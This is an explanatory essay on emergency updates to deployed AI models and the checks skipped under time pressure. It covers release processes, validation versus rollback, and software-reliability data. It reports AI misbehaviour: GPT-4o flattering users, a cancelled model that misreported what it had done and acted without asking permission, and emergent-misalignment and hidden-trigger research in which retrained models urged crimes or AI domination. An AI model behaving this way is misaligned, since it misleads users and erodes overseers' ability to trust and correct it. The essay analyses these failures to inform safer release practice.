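# Emergency model updates and the evaluation steps skipped under time pressure

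## What an emergency model update is, and what a normal release checks

An emergency model update is a change to a deployed model, or to the system around it, that the operator releases faster than its normal process allows because it judges the delay unacceptable. The model may be a bank's formula for predicting which borrowers will default, or a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Normally the operator validates a change before releasing it, which means that people, ideally other than the developers, check that the model does its job and find out where it fails. Validation often takes weeks, but in an emergency the operator believes it has only days or hours. There are three common views on what to do then. The first is to validate every change before release, however long that takes. The second is to release quickly, monitor the model, and undo the change if it goes wrong. The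 third is conditional release, which means using the model before validation is complete, under stated limits, with closer monitoring and a deadline for finishing validation.

Three things push an operator into an emergency update. The first is a regime change, a shift in the world that makes a model's training data a poor guide to what comes next. For example, a pandemic might shut workplaces within weeks when a lender's credit model was trained on years of steady employment. The second is an incident, where the model in use fails or does harm. OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's standing instructions late on a Sunday night in April 2025 because a new version of its GPT-4o model had begun flattering users and encouraging impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The third is competition. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI revised its safety policy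 that same month in a way that left room for releasing a model it rated a "critical risk" if a rival lab had already released a similar one.

The flattering version of GPT-4o was a routine release that had gone through the company's usual checks. The emergency updates came afterward, when the company rewrote the model's instructions on Sunday night and began returning to the older model on Monday. The routine release's failure is therefore evidence about the normal checks, and only indirectly about the harm of skipping them under time pressure.

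### What an operator can change, and how fast

A deployed AI system has several parts besides the trained model. When someone sends a chatbot a message, the surrounding software puts a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) in front of it, sends both to the model, and may run a separate classifier over the request and the answer to catch dangerous material. The operator can change any of these parts. Developers rarely publish how long such changes take, so the timings below are rough.

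| Part | What the operator changes | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Which model version serves which users, which tools are on, where thresholds sit | Minutes to a day |
| System prompt | The standing instructions | Hours |
| Safety classifier | A separate model that screens requests and answers | Hours to adjust a threshold, days or weeks to retrain |
| Fine-tuned weights | The model's own parameters, through further training | About a week for a narrow fix, months for a broad update |
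| Newly trained model | Everything, starting from the base model | Months |

A rollback, which returns users to an earlier version, seems to be the simplest configuration change because the operator only has to redirect traffic to a model that already exists. Even so, OpenAI took around 24 hours to roll GPT-4o back because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Changing the weights takes longer. Each of the five major updates that GPT-4o received in its first year involved new post-training, in which developers train a finished base model further, first on examples of good answers and then by rewarding responses that score well. On average, these broad updates came every two or three months.

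A narrower repair can be faster. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's newest flagship before its launch. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio reported a weakness in the model's refusals on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November.

These times measure the work of making a change and are a poor guide to how much the change will alter behaviour. An operator can switch off a classifier in moments, for example, but the effect can be large. One of SecureBio's benchmarks consists of requests for help in getting dangerous sequences past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of these requests, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused all of them.

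The same result also shows that one part of a system can hide a fault in another. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request on this benchmark even without classifiers, so the early variant had a regression, meaning that a previously acceptable behaviour had got worse. Anyone who tested only the complete product, with the classifiers on, would have missed it. SecureBio considered it worth fixing because attackers may get round a classifier and operators sometimes disable one for trusted customers. OpenAI's updated variant refused every request with the classifiers off.

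Small changes are also risky because they can reach so many users at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o episode, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and editing one sentence in a system prompt can affect all of their conversations. Test results from the old prompt may not hold under the new one. Changes can also interact. OpenAI's early assessment was that several adjustments to GPT-4o, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have made the model flatter users when combined. OpenAI later wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", having expected this update to be fairly subtle and not announced it.

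### The release sequence OpenAI published in May 2025

After the rollback, OpenAI described how it reviewed an ordinary ChatGPT update. The description covers one company, but it is a useful baseline because it separates checks that could stop a launch from checks that only informed the decision. A check of the first kind is a gate, meaning that the release must pass it and someone has the power to stop the release if it fails.

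Review began after developers had tested candidate changes separately and merged them into a single model. The first checks OpenAI listed were offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions and tasks run without users. They cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. These evaluations detect a drop in ability, and OpenAI also treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Experienced staff also talked to each candidate, informally called "vibe checks", to notice problems that a scored test or user survey would miss, such as a tone that seems wrong over a long conversation.

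OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. In May 2025 they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It was working on tests for hallucination (stating made-up information with confidence) and deception, but used those more to track progress than to stop a release.

Two further checks applied only to some releases. OpenAI tested models that might be at the frontier of capability for the ability to cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it ran these tests during development as well as before deployment, to detect when a model crossed a preset threshold. Frontier models and risky new products also went through red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company act as attackers.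 Since GPT-4, OpenAI has also let independent laboratories examine early versions of its models.

In the last step, an A/B test, OpenAI gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those for the existing model. This was the first evidence from real use, and it measured whether people liked the model.

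A staged rollout resembles an A/B test, except that the operator has already decided to release the change. A small share of users gets it first, and the operator widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). How many problems a rollout can reveal depends on how long each stage lasts. The GPT-4o update began rolling out on a Thursday and reached everyone on Friday, but OpenAI did not see clearly that something was wrong until Sunday.

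### What OpenAI has changed since

The May 2025 sequence is no longer current. In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measure or a tester's judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

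Some evidence suggests that the promise about blocking affected OpenAI's decisions. In September 2026 the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less lazy but had regressed on safety. According to the report, it did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. Astra was a planned release, though, so cancelling it did not leave users with a failing model. In an emergency, both releasing the update and blocking it have drawbacks, because blocking it leaves the failing model in use.

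OpenAI also added a new kind of test, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last reply, has the candidate write a new one, and searches the results for misbehaviour. This is meant to estimate how often a fault will appear in ordinary use, which deliberately difficult test questions do badly. The researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour before the release of one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and made retrospective estimates for others in the series. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, the worst by roughly a factor of ten. One advantage for an urgent update is that, once an operator has built the system, a wider search mostly needs more computing power and little extra staff time. However, OpenAI acknowledges that past conversations may stop being representative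 after a world event or a major product change, and recommends using the most recent data available to limit the problem.

By September 2026, checking also started earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists an alignment evaluation that could block the model from use inside the company, before public release was considered. Alignment here means, roughly, whether the model stays within what its operators and users have authorised. OpenAI ran regression tests to check that Astra resisted jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) found in earlier testing. It also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and after launch it monitored all use in which the model operated external tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the process into three stages: containing models in isolated environments during research,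 testing alignment and monitoring behaviour during internal use, and guarding against misuse and misalignment after public release.

Smaller updates now receive more formal treatment too. In May 2025 OpenAI described its safety testing for "big new launches" in system cards, which are its published reports on a model's safety. In October 2026 it issued a card for an incremental update. That card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on mental health, deception, users under 18 and cases that users had flagged. The card for a full release is broader. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also assesses biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities and describes the model's use inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from the same month, announced that four outside groups would evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within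 the company.

These checks take time, and SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a rare case where the dates are known. Its testers got access to the model on 26 October 2026, delivered interim findings four days later and a final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. This one outside check, in one field of risk, took 18 days, including a week in which OpenAI prepared a fix. An operator that plans to change a system prompt the same night might complete only the equivalent of the first few hours.

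### Five kinds of missing check

When an update goes wrong, critics tend to say that the operator skipped safety testing, which can mean several things that call for different remedies. An extra week helps an operator that left out an existing test, but not one that needed a test nobody has written.

An operator has *omitted* a check when it normally runs that check but leaves it out this time. A company that tries a set of known jailbreaks on every new model, then sends out a prompt edit without trying them, has omitted a check. If it runs half the set, it has omitted the other half. Clear public examples are scarce because outsiders seldom see an operator's internal list of tests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode, citing the Financial Times, records that OpenAI substantially reduced the time and resources it gave to safety testing in April 2025. OpenAI may have dropped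 tests or run the same tests faster. It also did not say which checks it ran on its Sunday-night prompt edit, so nobody outside the company can classify that change.

A release process can lack a needed check. When OpenAI launched the faulty GPT-4o update, its release process had no test for sycophancy, so following the process exactly would not have helped. The test was missing even though OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems and its published statement of intended behaviour discouraged sycophancy.

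A check is *too narrow* when it is meant to cover a kind of behaviour and the operator runs it as designed, but a model with a fault in that behaviour still passes. OpenAI's offline tests of behaviour generally looked good for the same update, but the company later judged that they were not broad or deep enough. Its A/B test had a more awkward limitation, because it relied on users' approval, which a model can win by flattering them.

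A check is *overruled* when it raises a warning and the operator releases the model anyway. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off. The company weighed this against good scores and trial users who liked the model, decided to launch, and later called that decision wrong. Overruling a warning is not always a mistake, since testers also raise false alarms, but it means the check was not acting as a gate. In its account of this routine release, OpenAI describes a check that never existed, checks that were too narrow and a warning that managers overruled, but no skipped test.

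A *postponed* check is one the operator intends to run after release. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI launched the research tool Deep Research in February 2025 and the model GPT-4.1 that April before publishing a safety report for either. A late report is weak evidence of late testing, because a company can take weeks to write up tests it has finished. In a conditional release, the operator openly postpones checks, and validation guidance for banks has allowed a version of this. The arrangement depends on a deadline and a named person who must meet it. Without those, an outsider cannot tell a postponed check from an omitted one.

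## The case for validating every change before release

The strictest view is that an operator should validate every change before releasing it, even in an emergency. On this view, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects on a trained model, so a patch that looks minor needs the same scrutiny as a new model. A popular service can also expose millions of people to a fault before the operator notices it. An operator in a hurry tends to leave out the people most likely to object, such as outside testers and staff who did not build the fix. If these claims hold, urgency makes an undetected fault more likely, so it is a bad reason to check less.

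The argument depends mostly on the claim that even small changes can do harm. If operators could recognise a harmless change in advance, they could release it unchecked with little risk. Researchers have tested the claim by making narrow changes to models and measuring what else changed.

### Harmless training data can weaken safety

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 prohibited uses and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. A second dataset, Dolly, had a somewhat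 smaller effect on both models.

More new data did not mean more damage. Training on ten deliberately harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, far more than training on the full Alpaca dataset did. Mixing safety examples into Alpaca helped only partly, with a rate of 21.8% for 250 examples and 22.1% for 1,000.

Those models are old, but the problem has also appeared in newer kinds of system. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks on audio models from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers had filtered the recordings to find risky ones, so that figure is closer to a worst case than to a typical result. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises one explanation, which is that safety training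 mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the model's parameters, so later training on something unrelated can easily disturb it.

### Emergent misalignment

Qi and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests. Training can also have a stranger side effect called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly on unrelated tasks. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and no warning about it (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, journal version 2026, first released February 2025). They asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The retrained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including advice to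 commit crimes and claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after training was about 50%.

Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Similar amounts of training on similar tasks therefore had very different results, which is good evidence that an operator cannot judge what a change will do by its size.

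The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it at OpenAI by training models on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers during reinforcement learning. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so reading the training data is unlikely to be a sufficient check.

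However, few operators would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code, and the effect is less common than the first results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also note that the original team had picked its eight questions because they drew interesting answers. On 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6% instead of 20%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a separate study of open models in which the rate was well under 1%.

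The kind of training data matters too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of these datasets, they also trained on a matched set that paired the same prompts with good answers, which caused almost no misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from flawed human-written data only when the retrained model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. An operator with clean data is probably at little risk of the most dramatic effects seen in the laboratory.

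A defender of full validation can reply that an operator in a hurry may not know whether its data is clean, and that a fault can also come from the reward signal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a fault. While training ChatGPT to offer an optional "Nerdy" personality, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. It applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The habit was harmless, but it came from ordinary production training with no sabotaged data.

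The laboratory effects are also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggested at first that a few good examples could realign a misaligned model almost at once. The researchers later traced most of this effect to differences in the length of the training answers, and after they equalized the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This is a reason to doubt that emergent misalignment is a stable property of a model, but it does not make the effects of a change easier to predict, since something as minor as answer length can alter the outcome.

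Predictions of how fine-tuning will affect a model may still improve. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test prompt before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that misalignment usually appeared late. In five of the seven training runs that showed the effect, they could stop before it began and keep at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had tracked a different model and doubted that stopping early would work. Both methods require testing the model, so they can reduce the work of validation but don't justify skipping it.

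### Correcting one fact can disturb others

Sometimes an urgent fault is a single false statement, and retraining seems excessive. Model editing techniques change selected weights directly so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. Of all the ways to change a model's weights, this seems the least likely to cause side effects.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, made ten edits to Meta's Llama 3 8B. They gave the original and edited versions the same prompts and had a language model describe how their answers seemed to differ. A second language model then tried to use each description to tell which version had written a new answer. On average, 41 of 135 descriptions based on prompts about personality and values passed this test, as did 37 of 50 based on prompts about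 people and social groups.

After an edit about Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers and often described entertainers as political figures. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. These were tendencies, and the second model could identify the edited version only moderately better than chance. But a standard yes-or-no test of the same personality traits showed almost no change, so an operator relying on that test would have concluded that the edits had no side effects.

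*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) reports more reassuring results. Its edits changed how models behaved in ethical scenarios but barely affected their scores for general knowledge and reasoning. However, those scores came from fixed benchmarks, which can miss the kind of changes that Pope and colleagues found. The 2025 paper also describes the small side effects as partly a danger, because a malicious edit could go unnoticed.

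An edit can also change too little. If a company has a new chief executive, a model that updates its answer about who runs the company should also update its answer about where the company's chief executive was born. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark for these related facts and found that editing methods often failed to update them. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best, which suggests that a temporary instruction may be a better emergency correction than a hurried edit to the weights.

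Narrow changes sometimes have only limited effects. Pope and colleagues also examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They found no detectable change on the personality prompts and mild damage to factual completions. An operator could not have known this without testing the model.

### A better average can hide new mistakes

Validation can mislead an operator who looks only at a total score. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in which of the eight had increased.

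The same problem affects simple accuracy, since a new model can get a case wrong that the old one got right, which is called a negative flip. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) brought this idea from image recognition to language models. Programmers can often test a software change by checking the parts of the program it affects, but a neural network does not divide into separate parts this way, so an update might change any answer.

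Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of small open models, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. But among the problems they compared from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the older models had solved 43 to 125, and each newer model failed 10 to 17 of those. Every update therefore had a negative flip rate, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong, of at least 8%.

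Suppose an operator tests an urgent update to a customer-service model on 1,000 questions. The old model answered 800 correctly. The new one gets 64 of those 800 wrong (a negative flip rate of 8%) but correctly answers 104 of the 200 that the old model got wrong.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 736 | 64 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 104 | 96 | 200 |
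| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has risen from 80% to 84%, so an operator looking only at the average would probably approve the release. But if the service handles a million similar questions a day, it will now get 64,000 wrong each day that it used to get right. Whether this matters depends on what those questions are about. If 20,000 of them are about how to report a stolen bank card, the update may do more harm than good.

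Emergency fixes may be especially prone to negative flips, where the updated model gets something wrong that the old one got right. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in a variety of updates, at rates above 60% in the worst cases, and found more of them when the overall improvement was small. A narrow repair usually improves the average only slightly. *FlipGuard* (2024) addresses negative flips in the training that teaches a model which answers people prefer, and developers use that kind of training to correct a chatbot's behaviour.

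Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs that an operator could use to catch negative flips automatically and send risky questions back to the old model. None of the signs, which included low confidence in the new answer, worked well across tasks and updates. When they sent the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model in three trials, only one trial produced a clear net gain. It is simpler to run both versions on the same questions and read the list of answers that got worse. This does not take long, so negative flips are a strong reason to compare versions answer by answer but a weaker reason to delay a release for weeks.

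All of this research concerns changes to a model's weights. Sheng and Lu leave system prompt changes for future work, yet a new system prompt is often the quickest emergency fix. There is therefore less evidence for validating *every* change than for validating every retrained or edited model.

### Reach, reviewers and the cost of waiting

A fault can reach many people before the operator understands it, as happened with the flattering GPT-4o update. Subtler faults can last longer. OpenAI first measured the rise in mentions of goblins after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and did not think it alarming. It traced the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4 the following March, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model had the same fault, and OpenAI had to suppress it with an added instruction.

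The evidence that rushing a release excludes people likely to object is mostly anecdotal. Outside testers such as SecureBio are easy to leave out because they need early access and time. Staff who use a model informally can also notice things that tests miss. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include them in its investigation, and employees spotted the problem in GPT-5.5 as soon as they tried it. But people who object also need the power to stop a release, and the testers who had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o didn't have it.

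The main objection to full validation is that a faulty model's reach also makes delay harmful. If OpenAI had spent two weeks validating its Sunday-night prompt edit, hundreds of millions of people would have kept using a model that encouraged impulsive acts. A developer has to weigh the unknown risk of a fix against a known harm that grows every day.

Supporters of full validation can reply, in part, that the operator does not have to leave the failing model running. It can return to a validated version or switch off the affected feature, then take its time over the repair. The case for full validation is therefore much more persuasive when the operator has a safe fallback. OpenAI had one with GPT-4o because the previous model still worked. A lender whose credit models all rely on data from before a pandemic has no good version to return to, and if it stops lending, it harms the customers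 who need credit.

### Faults that full validation misses

Delaying a release is worthwhile only if the extra checks find problems. The GPT-4o update had gone through OpenAI's normal process. Research on repairing misaligned models provides a more worrying example.

Training a misaligned model on good examples may look ideal as an emergency fix, but it can leave misalignment that the usual test questions miss. Wang and colleagues found that they could reverse emergent misalignment with about 200 such examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, however, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the usual misalignment questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original coding tasks.

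Diluting the bad data had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of computer code. A third remedy, adding a statement to the training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable, also left hidden triggers. Some of these were harmless instructions that meant the opposite of the added statement. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the remedies useful because they reduced misbehaviour overall.

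Supporters of full validation can fairly answer that imperfect checks are better than none, and that operators should add a test for any fault they miss. But these results also weaken the case for delay, because more time spent on the standard questions would have revealed little. The test that exposed the diluted GPT-4o used the same eight questions, with 100 answers to each, but added a system prompt that the researchers wrote because they knew what was in the training data.

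## The case for releasing quickly, watching and rolling back

If weeks of validation can still miss a fault, an operator might do better to release a fix immediately, watch what happens, and undo it if things get worse. Many software engineers treat ordinary code this way. They argue that small, frequent changes are easier to diagnose than large, occasional ones, and that real users do things no tester thought of. Since some faults will get through any process, they prioritize fast recovery over lengthy approval.

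Releasing changes one at a time makes faults easier to diagnose. If a team releases ten changes together and the product gets worse, any of the ten could be the cause, and so could an interaction between any of the 45 pairs. If the team releases them separately and watches after each, it knows which change triggered the problem. OpenAI might have found the cause of GPT-4o's flattery more easily if it had released the changes in that update separately. But a small release can still cause a serious fault, because even narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly.

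AI developers call their version of this view iterative deployment. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI argued that laboratory testing could not predict every way people would use or abuse a model, so it planned to release systems to a gradually widening group and improve them as it learned. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this, since a few days of real use revealed what the offline tests had missed. However, OpenAI also wrote in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training and before release, so this form of iterative deployment follows testing rather than replacing it. When a release is faulty, the harm also falls on users who never agreed to test it, rather than on the company. Even a trial on 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 would have involved five million people.

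### What the DORA surveys found

The best-known evidence for quick release comes from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. It measures change failure rate, the share of releases that degrade a service and need a repair such as a rollback or a hotfix (a rapid patch), and recovery time, how long a team takes to restore service afterwards. *State Of Dev Ops Report*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, reports that the best teams released many times a day and had failure rates below 15%, compared with 46–60% for the weakest. They also recovered in minutes rather than weeks.

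DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) also examined formal approval, in which a senior manager or an outside board must agree to each significant change. Respondents whose organisations required it were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often. The data also supported one possible explanation, that extra approvals slow teams down and lead them to release changes in larger, riskier batches. DORA recommends review by a colleague instead, backed by automated tests.

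This is weaker evidence against outside validation than it seems. Slow releases count towards a low performance rating, so an approval board can lower a team's score without affecting reliability. Causation may also run the other way, since DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, these boards miss errors because their members are too far from a change to understand its effects. That criticism does not apply to testers such as SecureBio, who examine the model itself.

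Nearly 5,000 people answered the survey for DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). More than half (56.5%) said they generally recovered from a failed release within a day, but about 15% needed over a week. Almost 38% said that more than 16% of their changes failed. DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability "a myth" because two of its seven groups of teams, about 40% of the sample, did well on both. Another 15% were stable but slower than most, so the survey shows that teams can be both fast and stable, but not that either quality causes the other.

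DORA also used its 2025 survey to test an argument similar to the case for quick rollback. Teams that used AI more released software faster but had more failures, which some people consider acceptable because those teams can also fix bugs faster. DORA found no sign that AI use reduced the harm that unstable releases do to products and staff.

HackerNoon's *Bye Bye DORA Flaws of the State of DevOps Reports* objects that DORA relies on subjective answers, does not publish its raw data and has a sponsor that benefits when customers release software often. People who like their workplace may describe it as both fast and reliable, which would create a correlation even if neither quality caused the other. The article points out that aviation software is reliable and changes rarely. It goes too far in claiming that DORA measures only speed, since DORA also measures the change failure rate. But that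 rate is the measure that fits DORA's theory worst. RedMonk's *DORA Report 2024* (2024) notes that medium performers had a lower failure rate than high performers that year, and that DORA acknowledged the measure had long been an outlier.

Studies of the Firefox browser, which moved to shorter release cycles in 2011, rely on development records instead of opinions. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) summarises earlier research that found quicker repairs and no significant increase in bugs after release, although users ran into bugs sooner. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) describes a comparison of 72,114 Firefox issue reports, which found that developers fixed issues faster after the switch but took longer to include the fixes in a release, so the fixes did not necessarily reach users faster. *Towards Release Strategy Optimization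 for Apps in Google Play* (2017) adds that Firefox developers fixed a smaller proportion of bugs under rapid release, and concludes that direct evidence of better quality was lacking.

Nearly all of this research concerns teams whose normal process is fast. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* studied urgent patches because the researchers knew of no earlier work on how they affected faults under rapid release. DORA advises making the normal process quick and reliable enough to handle emergencies too. Its evidence therefore supports building fast checks in advance much more than temporarily dropping the usual ones.

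### What waiting costs

A simple formula shows what someone who wants to validate first and someone who wants to release at once disagree about. Suppose the current model does a known harm of h per hour and validating the fix takes D hours, so that waiting costs hD. Validation lowers the chance that the fix contains a harmful regression from p0 to p1. A regression would do harm of g per hour for T hours, until the operator detects it and reverts the change. Waiting pays when

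(p0 − p1) × g × T > h × D

The unit of harm does not matter as long as h and g share it. Suppose h = 10, D = 24, p0 = 0.15, p1 = 0.05, g = 100 and T = 72. These numbers are invented, though many teams in DORA's survey report failure rates of around 15%. If the operator releases the fix at once, the expected harm is 0.15 × 100 × 72 = 1,080. If it waits, the old fault does 10 × 24 = 240 units of harm during the delay, and the remaining risk of a regression adds 0.05 × 100 × 72 = 360. The total is 600, so waiting is better in this case.

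The better option depends heavily on T, the time the operator needs to detect and revert a regression. With the other numbers unchanged, immediate release and waiting have the same expected harm when T is 24 hours. When T is 12 hours, the expected harm is 180 for immediate release and 300 for waiting. This is the best argument for investing in fast recovery, and more than half of DORA's respondents said they could restore service within a day.

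For a model, though, T may be much longer than a recovery time suggests. DORA's recovery time covers releases that fail and need immediate attention. DORA counts unplanned releases to repair faults separately, in its rework rate. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) explains that this rate captures defects that slip through without an immediate failure. Many model faults are of this kind. For example, OpenAI took about four days to begin its 24-hour rollback of the flattering GPT-4o.

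DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) estimates the annual cost of downtime by multiplying the number of releases, the failure rate, the recovery time and the cost per hour. In its example, a company adopts AI coding tools and goes from 50 releases a year to 56, while its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Recovery takes four hours and downtime costs $100,000 an hour, so the annual cost rises from $1 million to $1.344 million. The company would have to cut its recovery time to about three hours to cancel out the increase.

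### Trying the fix on a few users first

A staged rollout still delays the fix for most users, so it doesn't avoid the choice between waiting and releasing. In the same example, suppose the operator gives the fix to 1% of users for 24 hours and this trial catches every regression. The other 99% keep the failing model for a day, which causes 0.99 × 240 = 237.6 in harm. The 1% run a 15% risk of a regression, which adds 0.01 × 0.15 × 100 × 24 = 3.6. The total is about 241.

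| Option | Harm from the old fault | Expected harm from a regression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 0 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Validate for 24 hours, then release | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Trial on 1% of users that catches every regression | 237.6 | 3.6 | 241.2 |
| Trial on 1% of users that catches half of regressions | 237.6 | 543.6 | 781.2 |

Almost all the harm in the successful trial comes from withholding the fix from everyone outside it. In an emergency, a staged rollout therefore delays the fix for most users, as validation does, and is better than validation only if it catches more regressions in the same time. Validation in this example catches two-thirds of them, so a trial that catches half is worse. None of the totals includes the time needed to write a new fix if the first one is bad. If that took 48 hours, it would add 0.15 × 10 × 48 = 72 units to the successful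 trial's total, because the old fault would continue until the new fix was ready.

Large software companies have automated such trials. According to *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026), each phase of a rollout at Meta depends on health checks that compare a group that has the change with a control group. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) points out that analysts examine a standard A/B test once, at a fixed time, but a staged rollout needs continuous monitoring. Someone who checks an ordinary test every hour and stops at the first worrying result will raise many false alarms. Netflix uses a sequential test, which limits the overall chance of a false alarm however often anyone checks, so its software can stop a bad release as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*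 (2022) reports that this has caught both bugs and slowdowns.

These systems detect only the problems they measure, and a chatbot that flatters its users does not crash or slow down. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) explains a further difficulty during regime changes. The world keeps changing while the operator compares the old and new models, so a result from the first day of a trial may not hold on the third. The new model may also have been trained on data distorted by the same upheaval. Researchers have done little formal study of how well staged rollouts work under these conditions.

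### When rollback is unavailable or not enough

Rollback works best when the operator controls every copy of the model, harm shows quickly and stops when the change is reversed, and a safe earlier version exists. A developer that publishes a model's weights for download can't control every copy. It can release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but anyone who has the faulty one can keep using it, so T has no upper limit. This makes the case for validating first much stronger.

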